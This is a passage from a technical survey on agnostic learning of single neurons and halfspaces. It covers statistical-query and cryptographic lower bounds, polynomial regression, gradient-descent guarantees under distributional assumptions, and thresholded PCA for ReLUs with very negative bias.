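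4. Replace f by (1 − γ)f + γh, where γ = 2/(t + 2) in round t, counting from zero, and return to step 2.

No single neuron produced the residuals, so a learner that works only in the realizable case would be useless in step 3.

The procedure converges because the residual is, on average, the negative gradient of a convex loss. Goel and colleagues use

ℓ(f, y) = ∫₀^f (tanh(u) − y) du,

whose derivative with respect to f is tanh(f) − y. The squared loss of tanh(f) is not convex in f, so it would not serve here. The update in step 4 is a form of gradient descent called the *Frank–Wolfe method*. It looks through a permitted set for the element most correlated with the negative gradient, then moves part of the way towards it. The permitted set here contains all weighted averages of neurons. Correlation is linear, so no average can have a higher correlation than the best neuron in it, and a learner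 for single neurons is enough. For ReLUs with weight vectors of length at most 1, the excess loss after T rounds is at most 8/(T + 2). About 800 rounds bring it down to 0.01.

A query about the residuals is also a query about the original labels, because the subtracted function, tanh(f(x)), is known. If learning one neuron takes q queries, learning the network takes about q/ε. But learning the network requires at least 2^(d^c) queries for some constant c > 0, unless the query tolerance is below about d^(−k), so q must be at least about 2^(d^c)·ε.

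The number of neurons k cannot be arbitrarily large, because the cancellation between them also shrinks the network's output. Once that output is smaller than the permitted error, always predicting zero is good enough. For ReLUs, the proof can take k up to about ε^(−1/12). It then shows that, for some constants b and c between 0 and 1/2, any statistical-query learner for a ReLU needs either a tolerance below d^(−(1/ε)^b) or at least 2^(d^c)·ε queries.

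As ε shrinks, the factor ε weakens the bound on the number of queries, but the required tolerance becomes stricter. With b = 1/12, the tolerance tightens slowly. Ignoring constants, the exponent (1/ε)^b is 1.2 at ε = 0.1 and reaches 10 only at ε = 10⁻¹². For halfspaces, the same argument gives a much stricter tolerance of about d^(−1/ε), up to a constant in the exponent. The theorem is stated in terms of correlation with the labels, but Goel and colleagues show that a ReLU learner with a squared-loss guarantee can meet the correlation guarantee after rescaling its output.

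### Labels that differ only in the activation

Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis independently reached a similar conclusion in *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs* by constructing the hard labels directly. They looked for a function g of one Gaussian variable z that takes the values +1 and −1, switches between them at most k times, and is uncorrelated with 1, z, z², ..., z^(k−1). For k = 2, one such function is +1 when |z| < 0.674 and −1 otherwise. It is uncorrelated with 1 because each value has probability one half, and with z because it is symmetric around zero.

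The halfspace rule "yes if z > −0.674" still predicts these labels correctly 75% of the time. In general, a function g with k switches is a sum of k threshold functions, with plus or minus signs, and possibly a constant, so at least one of the thresholds must have a correlation with g of order 1/k.

The proof hides g in d dimensions by labeling each input x with g(⟨v,x⟩), where v is an unknown direction. The Hermite expansion of g has no terms below degree k, so the labels for two typical directions have a correlation of only about d^(−k/2). If ε is a small enough multiple of 1/k, a halfspace learner must do better than guessing, so it must detect v. It therefore needs at least d^(c/ε) queries of tolerance d^(−c/ε), for some constant c > 0. For ReLUs, a similar construction puts a fixed but unspecified power of 1/ε in the exponent. Theorists summarize both bounds as d^poly(1/ε).

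These labels contain no noise and, like a neuron's output, depend on a single direction. The model is misspecified only in the shape of its activation, which is enough to make the additive target hard.

For fixed ε, the boosting argument requires a number of queries exponential in a power of d, whereas this construction requires only polynomially many.

### L1 polynomial regression

The best known algorithm for halfspaces with an additive guarantee is *L1 polynomial regression*, which Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio introduced in 2005. It finds the polynomial p of degree at most m that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y| on the training data, a problem that linear programming can solve. It then picks a threshold t and classifies x as positive when p(x) > t.

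Suppose some polynomial has an average distance of at most ε from the best halfspace. The halfspace disagrees with the labels with probability OPT, and labels are ±1, so its average distance from them is 2·OPT. With enough data, the polynomial p fitted by minimizing absolute error therefore has an average distance of at most about 2·OPT + ε from the labels. A threshold drawn at random between −1 and 1 misclassifies an example with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2, so the best threshold has an error rate of at most about OPT + ε/2. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer, 2026) notes that versions that minimize squared error instead give only a constant-factor guarantee.

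A polynomial of degree m in d variables has about dᵐ coefficients. With 100 inputs, a polynomial of degree 4 has about 4.6 million coefficients, and one of degree 10 has about 47 trillion. For halfspaces, the required degree is proportional to 1/ε², so the running time is d^O(1/ε²).

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals*, proved that no statistical-query method can do much better. Their proof uses the duality of linear programs, which here takes the form

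max E[g(x)·f(x)] = min E|f(x) − p(x)|.

The minimum is over polynomials p of degree at most m, and the maximum is over functions g with values between −1 and 1 that are uncorrelated with every such polynomial. One direction is easy to check, since E[g·f] = E[g·(f − p)] ≤ E|f − p| for every such p and g.

Suppose that every polynomial of degree m is at an average distance of at least 2ε from a halfspace f. Then there is a function g that has a correlation of 2ε with f but none with any polynomial of degree m. If the labels are +1 or −1 with mean g(x), f has an error rate of 1/2 − ε, so an agnostic learner whose allowed excess error is slightly below ε must do better than guessing. When g varies along an unknown direction, a statistical-query learner needs either a tolerance of d^(−Ω(m)) or a number of queries exponential in a power of d to do this. So wherever regression at degree m fails,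 there are labels on which every statistical-query method with comparable resources also fails. For halfspaces, the lower bound is d^Ω(1/ε²), which matches polynomial regression up to the constant in the exponent.

For other classifiers, a general bound on the degree depends on the *Gaussian surface area* Γ, which is the size of the boundary between the classifier's two outputs, weighted by the Gaussian density. Pesenti and colleagues reduced this bound from order Γ²/ε⁴ to Γ²/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor. They average the classifier over small perturbations of the input, which blurs the boundary, and then approximate the result. For thresholds of degree-k polynomials, the new bound is roughly k²/ε², which nearly equals the lower bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues.

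### What the exponent means for a fixed ε

The lower bounds rule out statistical-query learners whose complexity is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. They do not rule out a polynomial-time learner for any particular ε, because d^O(1/ε²) is polynomial in d when ε is fixed. For a halfspace, halving ε quadruples the exponent in the running time, while a learner with unlimited time would need only four times as many examples.

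In practice, achieving a fixed ε may still take too many steps. If the constant in the exponent were 1, an ε of 0.1 would take about d¹⁰⁰ steps, or 10²⁰⁰ for 100 inputs. The theorems describe how the number of steps has to grow, but the constants are not known well enough to tell whether a particular ε is feasible on a particular dataset.

### Cryptographic hardness

A statistical-query bound does not rule out other kinds of algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, which can learn noise-free parities. To cover all algorithms, theorists show that a fast learner could be used to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, usually *Learning with Errors* (LWE). In LWE, a secret vector s has whole-number entries between 0 and q − 1. Each example consists of a random vector x and the value ⟨s,x⟩ plus a small error, with all arithmetic modulo q. With q = 7, s = (2, 5) and x = (3, 1), the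 exact value is 11, which is 4 modulo 7, and the error might change it to 5. The task is to distinguish such examples from random numbers. Gaussian elimination would solve it if there were no errors.

In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren turned a continuous version of LWE into labels for Gaussian inputs. The label is +1 if ⟨s,x⟩, rounded down, is even, and −1 if it is odd. This divides space into parallel stripes with alternating labels. Distinguishing these labels from coin flips is as hard as LWE, but a halfspace whose boundary lies along the edge of a central stripe does slightly better than guessing. On each side of the boundary, the stripes it labels correctly and incorrectly nearly cancel, leaving a surplus of about half a correct stripe. For stripes of width 0.1, the halfspace is correct about 52%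 of the time. A learner that came close enough to that accuracy would distinguish the labels from coin flips and so solve LWE.

The proof assumes that LWE takes nearly exponential time. For halfspaces, the lower bound is close to d^(1/(ε√(log d))²) and applies when ε is slightly below 1/√(log d). For ReLUs, the exponent is also some power of 1/ε, and ε must be below about 1/(log d)². Previously, the best lower bound for all algorithms was d^Ω(log(1/ε)), which came from sparse parities.

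Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, obtained a similar bound for Gaussian halfspaces, with an exponent of nearly 1/ε². It requires the worst-case assumption that no efficient algorithm can approximate the shortest vectors in every lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Because a fast learner would yield an algorithm that works on every lattice, the bound holds even if the problem is easy for most lattices.

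*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the LWE result to halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. The earlier proof compared two parallel halfspaces, at least one of which had to be off-centre, so it left open whether the offset caused the difficulty. Huang and Juba prove that the centred halfspace whose boundary is perpendicular to the secret vector already has a sufficient advantage. Under the LWE assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm reaches an ε of 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c), for any constant c > 0. The best known polynomial-time algorithms reach only a constant ε. Part of the range in between remains open, but it is narrow, because 1/√(log d) is still about 0.27 when d is a million.

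If the marginal is arbitrary, the problem is hard even when ε is constant. Tiegel proves this assuming the same lattice problems are hard. Earlier proofs relied on less well-understood assumptions about random logic formulas or covered only statistical-query methods.

### Smoothed agnostic learning

Since the full additive target is so expensive, some researchers have weakened the competitor instead of the guarantee. In *smoothed agnostic learning*, the learner has to do nearly as well as the best classifier would do if Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ perturbed each input before classification. The benchmark is

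OPT_σ = min over f of Pr[f(x + σz) ≠ y],

where z is a standard Gaussian vector. The learner still sees the original inputs, and σ = 0 gives ordinary agnostic learning.

Perturbation removes the advantage of classifiers that depend on very precise boundaries. On the stripes of width 0.1, a perturbation of σ = 0.1 reduces the halfspace's lead over guessing from 2 percentage points to about 0.01. A learner that only guesses then meets the target for any ε above about 0.0002.

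The best known method is again L1 polynomial regression, whose running time in this setting has an exponent of about log(1/ε)/σ². *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2026) shows that the exponent for any statistical-query method is at least of order log(1/ε) + 1/(σ + ε)², even for halfspaces and Gaussian inputs. The proof follows the duality argument for ordinary agnostic learning but replaces the halfspace with its smoothed version.

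For σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, with all constants set to 1, the exponent is about 87 in the lower bound and about 460 for the algorithm. Without smoothing, the exponent 1/ε² is 10,000. Smoothing therefore greatly reduces the exponent when ε is much smaller than σ, but the complexity still cannot be polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/σ together.

### Is gradient descent to blame?

For a ReLU, correlational queries may be somewhat weaker than general ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues measure a ReLU's error by the square root of its squared loss, and prove a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε^(4/3)) for correlational methods, which include gradient descent on the squared loss, and d^Ω(1/ε) for all statistical-query methods. The exponent 4/3 comes from the ReLU's Hermite expansion. The nonzero coefficient at degree j shrinks like j^(−5/4), so the squared coefficients above degree m sum to about m^(−3/2). For the square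 root of that sum to be as small as ε, m must be about ε^(−4/3).

Ordinary least-squares regression on polynomials of this degree needs only correlational queries and matches the first of these bounds, so no correlational method can do much better than regression. A general statistical-query method might, but its exponent would still have to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants again, the exponent is about 22 for regression, and the lower bound for a general statistical-query method is about 10.

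The limits on efficiently matching the best neuron apply to every statistical-query method, not just gradient descent. All known algorithms with non-trivial guarantees for these problems are statistical-query methods or have versions that are. Gradient descent and other methods can differ meaningfully only on an easier target, such as the constant-factor guarantee, which some polynomial-time algorithms achieve.

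## When does gradient descent come close to the best single neuron?

Gradient descent achieves an error within a constant factor of the best neuron's when the inputs are well spread out and the best neuron is active on a fair share of them. Known hardness results rule out an efficient method that achieves this for arbitrary inputs or with a constant factor of one.

### Bounded inputs

The squared loss of a single neuron can have exponentially many bad local minima, so it is not obvious that gradient descent works at all. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, analyzed gradient descent on the training loss, starting from zero weights. They assumed that the labels are bounded and that every input has length at most B, and they compared the result with neurons that have no bias and a weight vector of length at most 1. If the activation is strictly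 increasing, then one of the steps reaches a loss of C·OPT + ε, where

C = 12(K/s)³ + 2.

Here K is the largest slope of the activation and s is its smallest slope between −2B and 2B. About 1/ε² examples are enough.

For the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), this formula gives C ≈ 164 when B = 1 and C ≈ 2 × 10¹² when B = 5, so the guarantee is useful only for short inputs. This dependence on B explains why the theorem does not contradict the hardness result of Diakonikolas and colleagues, which covers sigmoids on arbitrary inputs.

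A ReLU has slope zero for negative arguments, so s = 0 and the formula gives no guarantee. For the ReLU, Frei and colleagues added an assumption called marginal spread, which requires the inputs to have at least some fixed density on a disc around the origin in every two-dimensional projection. They proved a weaker guarantee of O(√OPT) + ε. If OPT is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, which is 100 times larger. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because Yehudai and Shamir had constructed bounded inputs on which gradient descent from a random start usually stays above a fixed loss, even though a ReLU produced the labels. Frei and colleagues did not know whether the square root came from their proof or from the shape of the loss, but later work showed that it came from the proof.

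### A convex surrogate

Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression*, gave the first efficient algorithm that reaches O(OPT) + ε for a ReLU. The ReLU has no bias, and the inputs must be isotropic (mean zero and variance one in every direction) and log-concave, a family that includes the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on any convex body. Their algorithm runs gradient descent on a different loss, called a *surrogate*:

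L_sur(w) = E[∫₀^⟨w,x⟩ (σ(a) − y) da].

The boosting argument for hardness uses the same kind of integral, with tanh as the activation. The gradient of the surrogate is

∇L_sur(w) = E[(σ(⟨w,x⟩) − y)·x].

This is the squared-loss gradient without the slope σ′(⟨w,x⟩), up to a factor of 2. For a ReLU, inputs on which the neuron outputs zero therefore still affect the step. The surrogate is convex for every non-decreasing activation, so every local minimum is global.

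We still need to show that the minimizer of the surrogate has a small squared loss. The calculation is short for Gaussian inputs, because E[σ(⟨w,x⟩)·x] = w/2. The gradient of the surrogate is therefore w/2 − E[y·x], which is zero at w = 2E[y·x]. Let v be the best weight vector and r = y − σ(⟨v,x⟩) its error, so that E[r²] = OPT. Then w − v = 2E[r·x]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[r·x] has length at most √OPT, so w and v are at most 2√OPT apart. The slope of a ReLU is at most 1, so the outputs of the two neurons also differ by at most 2√OPT in root mean square. Since v has a root mean squared error of √OPT, that of w is at most 3√OPT, and its loss is at most 9·OPT.

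In this case, the d correlational queries for E[y·x] are enough for a constant-factor approximation. For other log-concave inputs, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the surrogate still curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so the same conclusion holds with a different constant.

An improper learner brings the factor down to 1 + η, for any fixed η > 0. Once w is close to v, one neuron can be on while the other is off only near the boundary ⟨w,x⟩ = 0, apart from rare inputs. The learner outputs 0 well below the boundary, a fitted linear function well above it, and a fitted polynomial of degree about 1/η³ in the band between. The running time grows roughly as d^(1/η³), which is d^8 for η = 0.5 and d^1000 for η = 0.1.

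### Why the gradient points towards the best neuron

Two papers from 2022 showed that the surrogate is unnecessary. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent*, ran gradient descent on the squared loss plus a penalty term. For isotropic log-concave inputs and no bias term, they obtained error O(OPT) + ε for both the ReLU and the sigmoid, and proved that essentially every point where the gradient vanishes is a good solution.

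Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent*, allowed a bias and used no penalty. They assumed Gaussian inputs, a best weight vector whose length lies between two positive constants, and a bias bounded in absolute value by a constant. Under these assumptions, gradient descent on the population loss, started from random weights and zero bias, reaches O(OPT) + ε in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. The theorem holds with constant probability and applies to the best step of the run, not necessarily the last, so the learner has to compare the steps on fresh data. The same proof works for some other input distributions that are similarly spread out.

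The proof compares the pull of the best neuron with the pull of the label errors. Append a constant 1 to every input so that the bias becomes one more weight, and let v again be the best weight vector. A small enough step moves w closer to v whenever ⟨∇L(w), w − v⟩ is positive. Splitting σ(⟨w,x⟩) − y into the difference between the two neurons and the error of the best one gives

½⟨∇L(w), w − v⟩ = S + N,

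S = E[(σ(⟨w,x⟩) − σ(⟨v,x⟩))·⟨w − v,x⟩·1{⟨w,x⟩ > 0}],

N = E[(σ(⟨v,x⟩) − y)·⟨w − v,x⟩·1{⟨w,x⟩ > 0}].

S is the signal and N is the noise.

Where both neurons are active, the quantity inside S is ⟨w − v,x⟩², which is never negative. Where only the current neuron is active, ⟨w,x⟩ is positive and ⟨v,x⟩ is not, so the quantity is positive. Everywhere else it is zero. S is therefore at least the contribution from inputs where both neurons are active. If these inputs are common enough and vary in every direction, then S ≥ κ‖w − v‖² for some constant κ > 0.

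The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the noise to |N| ≤ √OPT·‖w − v‖. Together, the two bounds give

½⟨∇L(w), w − v⟩ ≥ ‖w − v‖·(κ‖w − v‖ − √OPT).

The right-hand side is positive as long as w is more than √OPT/κ away from v. With a step size of order 1/d, each step then moves w closer to v, until the distance is at most a constant multiple of √OPT. At that distance the loss is O(OPT), by the same argument as for the surrogate.

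For Gaussian inputs and a ReLU without a bias, κ is about 0.09 when w and v are at right angles and rises to 0.5 as they line up. If OPT = 0.0001, the bound guarantees progress until the distance is about 0.02. The loss is then at most (0.01 + 0.02)² = 0.0009, or 9·OPT.

The guarantee is O(OPT) because the signal bound is quadratic in the distance while the noise bound is linear. Frei and colleagues' proof for the ReLU replaced the distance in the noise bound with its maximum value of 1. This kept the noise bound at order √OPT however close w came to v, so the bound on the final loss was also of order √OPT. They also showed that gradient descent reaches OPT + ε if the label errors average to zero at every input, because N then vanishes. Arbitrary labels can line up against w − v and make N as negative as the bound allows.

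The argument still needs a reason for κ to stay above zero. Let D(w) be the mean squared difference between the outputs of neurons w and v. Expanding the square gives

D(0) − D(w) ≤ 2E[σ(⟨w,x⟩)·σ(⟨v,x⟩)].

If w is better than the zero vector by a fixed amount, the right-hand side must be at least that large. The product inside it is nonzero only where both neurons are active, so both must be active on a constant fraction of the inputs. Awasthi and colleagues prove that a random start has this advantage over the zero vector with constant probability, and that gradient descent keeps it until the loss is O(OPT).

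### Sharpness

All of the ReLU results so far assume that the inputs are spread out in every direction. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, need this only for inputs on which the best neuron v is clearly active. They require constants γ, λ > 0 such that, for every direction u of length 1,

E[⟨u,x⟩²·1{⟨v,x⟩ ≥ γ‖v‖}] ≥ λ.

For Gaussian inputs and γ = 0.5, the condition holds with λ ≈ 0.31. The only other requirement on the inputs is that the probability of a value larger than r, in any direction, falls at least as fast as r⁻⁵. These conditions allow heavy-tailed distributions and some discrete distributions that have no density, such as one on the corners of a cube.

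The algorithm is stochastic gradient descent on the convex surrogate, with a small batch of examples per step. Its analysis relies on *sharpness*, a lower bound on how fast a function f rises away from its minimizers:

f(w) − min f ≥ (μ/2)·(distance from w to the nearest minimizer)².

Sharpness is weaker than the curvature condition in the 2020 proof, which must hold between every pair of points. Wang and colleagues first consider the surrogate with each label y replaced by σ(⟨v,x⟩). This function is sharp around v, though computing it requires knowing v. The real surrogate has a similar property outside a small region around v, and inside that region the loss is already O(OPT).

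The number of examples is proportional to d, up to powers of log(1/ε), when the tails of the inputs fall exponentially, and about d/ε when they fall like r⁻⁶.

The results also cover other activations whose slope is at most some b everywhere and at least some a > 0 for positive arguments. The factor C grows as a power of b/a and becomes infinite when a = 0, for example when the activation stays at zero until its argument reaches 3.

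### Smoothing for any monotone activation

In *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation*, Zarifis, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a lower bound on the activation's slope when inputs are Gaussian. Their algorithm reaches C·OPT + ε whenever the activation is known, never decreases and has a bounded slope. C is a universal constant that does not depend on the dimension, the slope or the length of the weight vector. The result covers ReLUs with any fixed bias. If the bias is unknown, a learner can try a grid of values and keep the best result.

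The algorithm adds noise to the inputs by replacing each x with ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·z, where z is a fresh Gaussian vector, and leaves the label unchanged. In the gradient, this replaces the slope σ′(⟨w,x⟩) with its average over the noise. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so its average is the probability that the neuron is on after the noise is added. Inputs that narrowly miss the threshold therefore still contribute to the gradient.

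Smoothing helps most when w is far from v. Suppose the bias is −3 and both weight vectors have length 1, so each neuron is active on a fraction p = 0.00135 of the inputs. If the vectors are at right angles, the ratio of signal to worst-case noise is proportional to p^(3/2) without smoothing and to p with full smoothing, which is 27 times larger. The best choice of ρ is the cosine of the angle between w and v. This angle is unknown during training, so the algorithm starts with a lot of smoothing noise and reduces it a little at each step.

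Besides smoothing, the proof needs a starting direction within an angle of at most about 1/√log(1/ε) of v, and a random direction in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to v. To find a closer start, the algorithm first replaces each label y with 1 if y ≥ t and 0 otherwise, for a suitable threshold t. Because the activation σ never decreases, σ(⟨v,x⟩) exceeds t only on one side of a hyperplane, so the new labels match a halfspace, with some errors. An existing robust halfspace learner can then find an approximate direction.

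The algorithm's main loop uses only correlational queries, but its starting step uses averages of 1{y ≥ t}·g(x), which are not linear in y, so the algorithm as a whole is not correlational. Guo and Vijayaraghavan proved that no efficient correlational algorithm reaches a constant factor for ReLUs with arbitrary bias, so some non-correlational step is unavoidable in that case.

Wang and colleagues later extended the constant-factor guarantee to activations that are monotone but unknown, again for Gaussian inputs. Their updates follow a direction that is built from the structure of the problem and is not the gradient of the usual losses.

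### How often the neuron must be active

The guarantees for plain gradient descent all require the best neuron to respond to a substantial fraction of the inputs. For strictly increasing activations, the lower bound on the slope ensures this. An unbiased ReLU is active on half of all Gaussian inputs. With a weight vector of length 1, the fraction falls to 16% at a bias of −1 and to 0.13% at −3. A large positive bias is not a problem, because the neuron is then almost linear and ordinary linear regression works.

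The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues holds for any fixed limit on the bias, but its constant gets worse as the limit grows. According to Guo and Vijayaraghavan, when the bias is very negative, the approximation factor of such methods depends polynomially on 1/OPT, so it is no longer constant. The signal argument weakens because it relies on inputs that activate both neurons. Two neurons with bias −3 and perpendicular unit weight vectors are both active on only about two inputs in a million, which leaves very little signal to outweigh the label errors.

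## Where does gradient descent fail on a single neuron while another method succeeds?

Gradient descent on the squared loss can fail when the best neuron is a ReLU with a very negative bias, which outputs zero on almost every input. For Gaussian inputs and arbitrary labels, Guo and Vijayaraghavan gave a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches a squared loss of O(OPT) + ε for any bias, and proved that no efficient correlational method can achieve this. Their algorithm uses some statistical queries that are not linear in the label, but only to find the approximate direction of the neuron's weight vector.

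The algorithm runs in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and an upper bound on the length of the weight vector. It is a proper learner if the zero function counts as a ReLU with a bias of minus infinity. For every constant α, a correlational learner that guarantees error at most α·OPT + ε needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or a tolerance of d^(−F(ε)), where F(ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks.

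General statistical queries are enough to reach the constant-factor target efficiently, but correlational queries are not. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that neither kind of query efficiently reaches the stricter target OPT + ε.

### A one-dimensional example

Guo and Vijayaraghavan show the problem with a single Gaussian input x and a neuron with weight 1 and bias b < 0. The labels are

y = σ(x + b) for x ≥ 0, and y = √(2·OPT) for x < 0,

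with OPT = Φ(b)/(100αb²). Here Φ(b) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below b, which is also the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is active. The neuron fits the labels exactly for x ≥ 0 and outputs 0 for x < 0, so its squared loss is half of 2·OPT, or OPT. For very negative b, the zero function has a loss of about 200α·OPT. That is far above α·OPT, so when ε is small enough the learner can't simply output zero.

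The simplest correlational query about the weight is E[xy]. If training starts with zero weight and a positive bias, the neuron is active everywhere, and the first gradient step moves the weight in the direction of E[xy]. The true neuron contributes a positive amount, E[x·σ(x + b)] = Φ(b), to this average. Noise on the negative inputs contributes about −0.4·√(2·OPT). For α = 3, the two contributions are as follows.

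| Bias b | Loss of the zero function, as a multiple of OPT | Neuron's contribution | Noise's contribution | E[xy] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 410 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | −4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| −4 | 470 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | −1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| −5 | 510 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | −3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | −3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The correlation has the right sign at b = −3 but the wrong sign at b = −4. At b = −5, the noise contributes 12 times as much to the correlation as the neuron does, even though ignoring the neuron would add about 500 times as much loss as ignoring the noise.

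The sign reverses because loss is quadratic in the label and correlation is linear. A constant error c on half the inputs adds c²/2 to the loss and 0.4c to the size of the correlation, so making c 100 times smaller cuts the loss by a factor of 10,000 but the correlation only by a factor of 100. The neuron, in contrast, is rarely active, but its output is fairly large when it is, typically about 1/|b|, so its mean square and its correlation with x are both proportional to Φ(b), apart from powers of b. Noise with a loss of order Φ(b) can have a correlation of order √Φ(b). At b = −5, Φ(b) is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and its square root is 5.4 × 10⁻⁴.

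In one dimension, a learner could recover by trying both signs of the weight. In higher dimensions, the noise can follow a different direction. Suppose the weight vector v has length 1, u is perpendicular to it, and every input with ⟨u,x⟩ < 0 has √(2·OPT) added to its label. Then

E[y·x] = Φ(b)·v − 0.4·√(2·OPT)·u,

and at b = −5 this vector makes an angle of about 85 degrees with v.

### Later gradient steps

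Once the current neuron has a negative bias too, its gradient depends only on the inputs that activate it. Let w be its weight vector, of length 1, and let v⊥ be the direction, perpendicular to w, in which w must turn to approach v. If the current bias is also b, a gradient step turns w towards v only if

E[y·⟨v⊥,x⟩·1{⟨w,x⟩ ≥ |b|}] > 0.

The current neuron's own output drops out because ⟨v⊥,x⟩ has mean zero and is independent of ⟨w,x⟩.

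The Gaussian density falls so quickly that nearly all the inputs that activate w lie in a thin strip just past the threshold. Guo and Vijayaraghavan point out that the best neuron is active in only a small part of this strip unless w is already close to v, so label errors in the rest of the strip can determine the sign of the average.

Suppose w and v are perpendicular, as they nearly are after a random start in high dimensions. The best neuron contributes Φ(b)² to the average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, label errors with a mean square of OPT can contribute as much as √(OPT·Φ(b)) in the opposite direction. With b = −3 and the same OPT as in the table, the neuron contributes 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and the errors can contribute up to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 14 times as much, even though E[xy] still had the right sign at this bias.

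### Why other correlational queries do not help

A correlational learner can query many other averages, so these examples do not yet rule out a better gradient method. The lower bound covers all such averages by using labels from a slightly altered neuron, and it relies on the neuron's Hermite expansion.

For a ReLU with bias b < 0, the coefficient of degree k ≥ 2 is

c_k = H_{k−2}(|b|)·φ(b)/√(k!),

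where φ is the Gaussian density and H_j is the Hermite polynomial of degree j before rescaling. The square of each coefficient contains φ(b)², whereas the mean square of the whole neuron is only about 2φ(b)/|b|³. For any fixed set of degrees, the share of the mean square therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to φ(b), apart from powers of |b|. Degrees 0 to 4 together hold 46% of the neuron's mean square at b = −3, 7% at b = −4 and 0.3% at b = −5.

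Guo and Vijayaraghavan use this fact to build the hard labels in three steps:

1. Choose b so that σ(z + b) has a mean square of 3ε.
2. Remove the Hermite terms of degrees 0 to t, where t is as large as possible while the removed part has a mean square of at most ε/α. Call the remaining function g.
3. Label each input x with g(⟨v,x⟩), where v is one of exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions.

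The original neuron σ(⟨v,x⟩ + b) differs from these labels only by the removed terms, so OPT is at most ε/α. A learner that guarantees α·OPT + ε must therefore reach a loss of at most 2ε. The zero function has a loss of at least (3 − 1/α)ε, or 2.67ε for α = 3, so the learner must do better than the zero function, which requires some information about v.

Correlational queries give very little information about v. The correlation between the labels for two directions u and v is at most |⟨u,v⟩|^(t+1) times their mean square, because the labels have no terms of lower degree. A correlational learner therefore needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of d^(−Ω(t)), by the counting argument for nearly uncorrelated functions. As ε shrinks, b becomes more negative and t grows without limit.

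Only the shape of the activation is misspecified, as with the hard labels for the additive target. Here the labels lack a few small low-degree terms that every such neuron has.

The table below works out the construction for α = 3 and d = 10,000, with all constants in the bound set to 1. At this dimension, two random directions have an inner product of about 0.01.

| Bias b | ε | Highest removed degree t | Examples per correlational query | Examples that contain 10,000 active inputs |
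|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 10⁶ | 7 × 10⁶ |
| −4 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| −5 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

The last column is a rough measure of how much data any method needs, because inputs on which the neuron outputs zero give little information about its weights. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) proves that a learner needs about d/Φ(b) labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get an error well below Φ(b), even if a ReLU fits the labels perfectly and the learner may choose which inputs in a random pool to have labeled.

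A rarely active neuron is thus hard for any algorithm to learn, partly because few examples activate it. In this calculation, the computational obstacle adds no further difficulty at b = −3, but at b = −5 a correlational learner needs about 3,000 times as many examples as the scarcity of active inputs alone would require.

### Finding the direction from large labels

The algorithm avoids the obstacle by ignoring labels for which |y| is below a threshold. In both constructions, the misleading part of the labels consists of tiny values spread over many inputs, which a correlational query adds up. At b = −5, for example, the removed Hermite terms have a root mean square of about 0.00003, while the neuron typically outputs about 0.2 when it is active.

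Guo and Vijayaraghavan keep only the inputs with |y| ≥ 1/|b| and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out. They call this *thresholded PCA*. It computes the matrix

M = E[x·xᵀ·1{|y| ≥ 1/|b|}]

and takes its top eigenvector, the direction u of length 1 that maximizes the average of ⟨u,x⟩²·1{|y| ≥ 1/|b|}.

To see why this works, suppose first that the labels come exactly from a neuron with b = −5. The threshold keeps the inputs with ⟨v,x⟩ ≥ 5.2, about one in ten million. Among them, ⟨v,x⟩² averages 29, while the squared coordinate in any direction perpendicular to v still averages 1, so the top eigenvector is v, up to sign.

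With arbitrary labels, an adversary can interfere in two ways:

- It can raise labels above the threshold where the neuron outputs zero. Raising one label from 0 to 0.2 costs a squared error of 0.04. With the OPT from the one-dimensional example, the adversary can afford this on about one input in a billion, or 1% of the number that the threshold keeps. Even if all of these inputs lie far out in a single wrong direction, v contributes about 20 times as much to M.
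- It can push the neuron's own large labels below the threshold. This is cheapest for labels that are only just above it, but Guo and Vijayaraghavan prove that the budget runs out while a constant fraction of the neuron's contribution remains.

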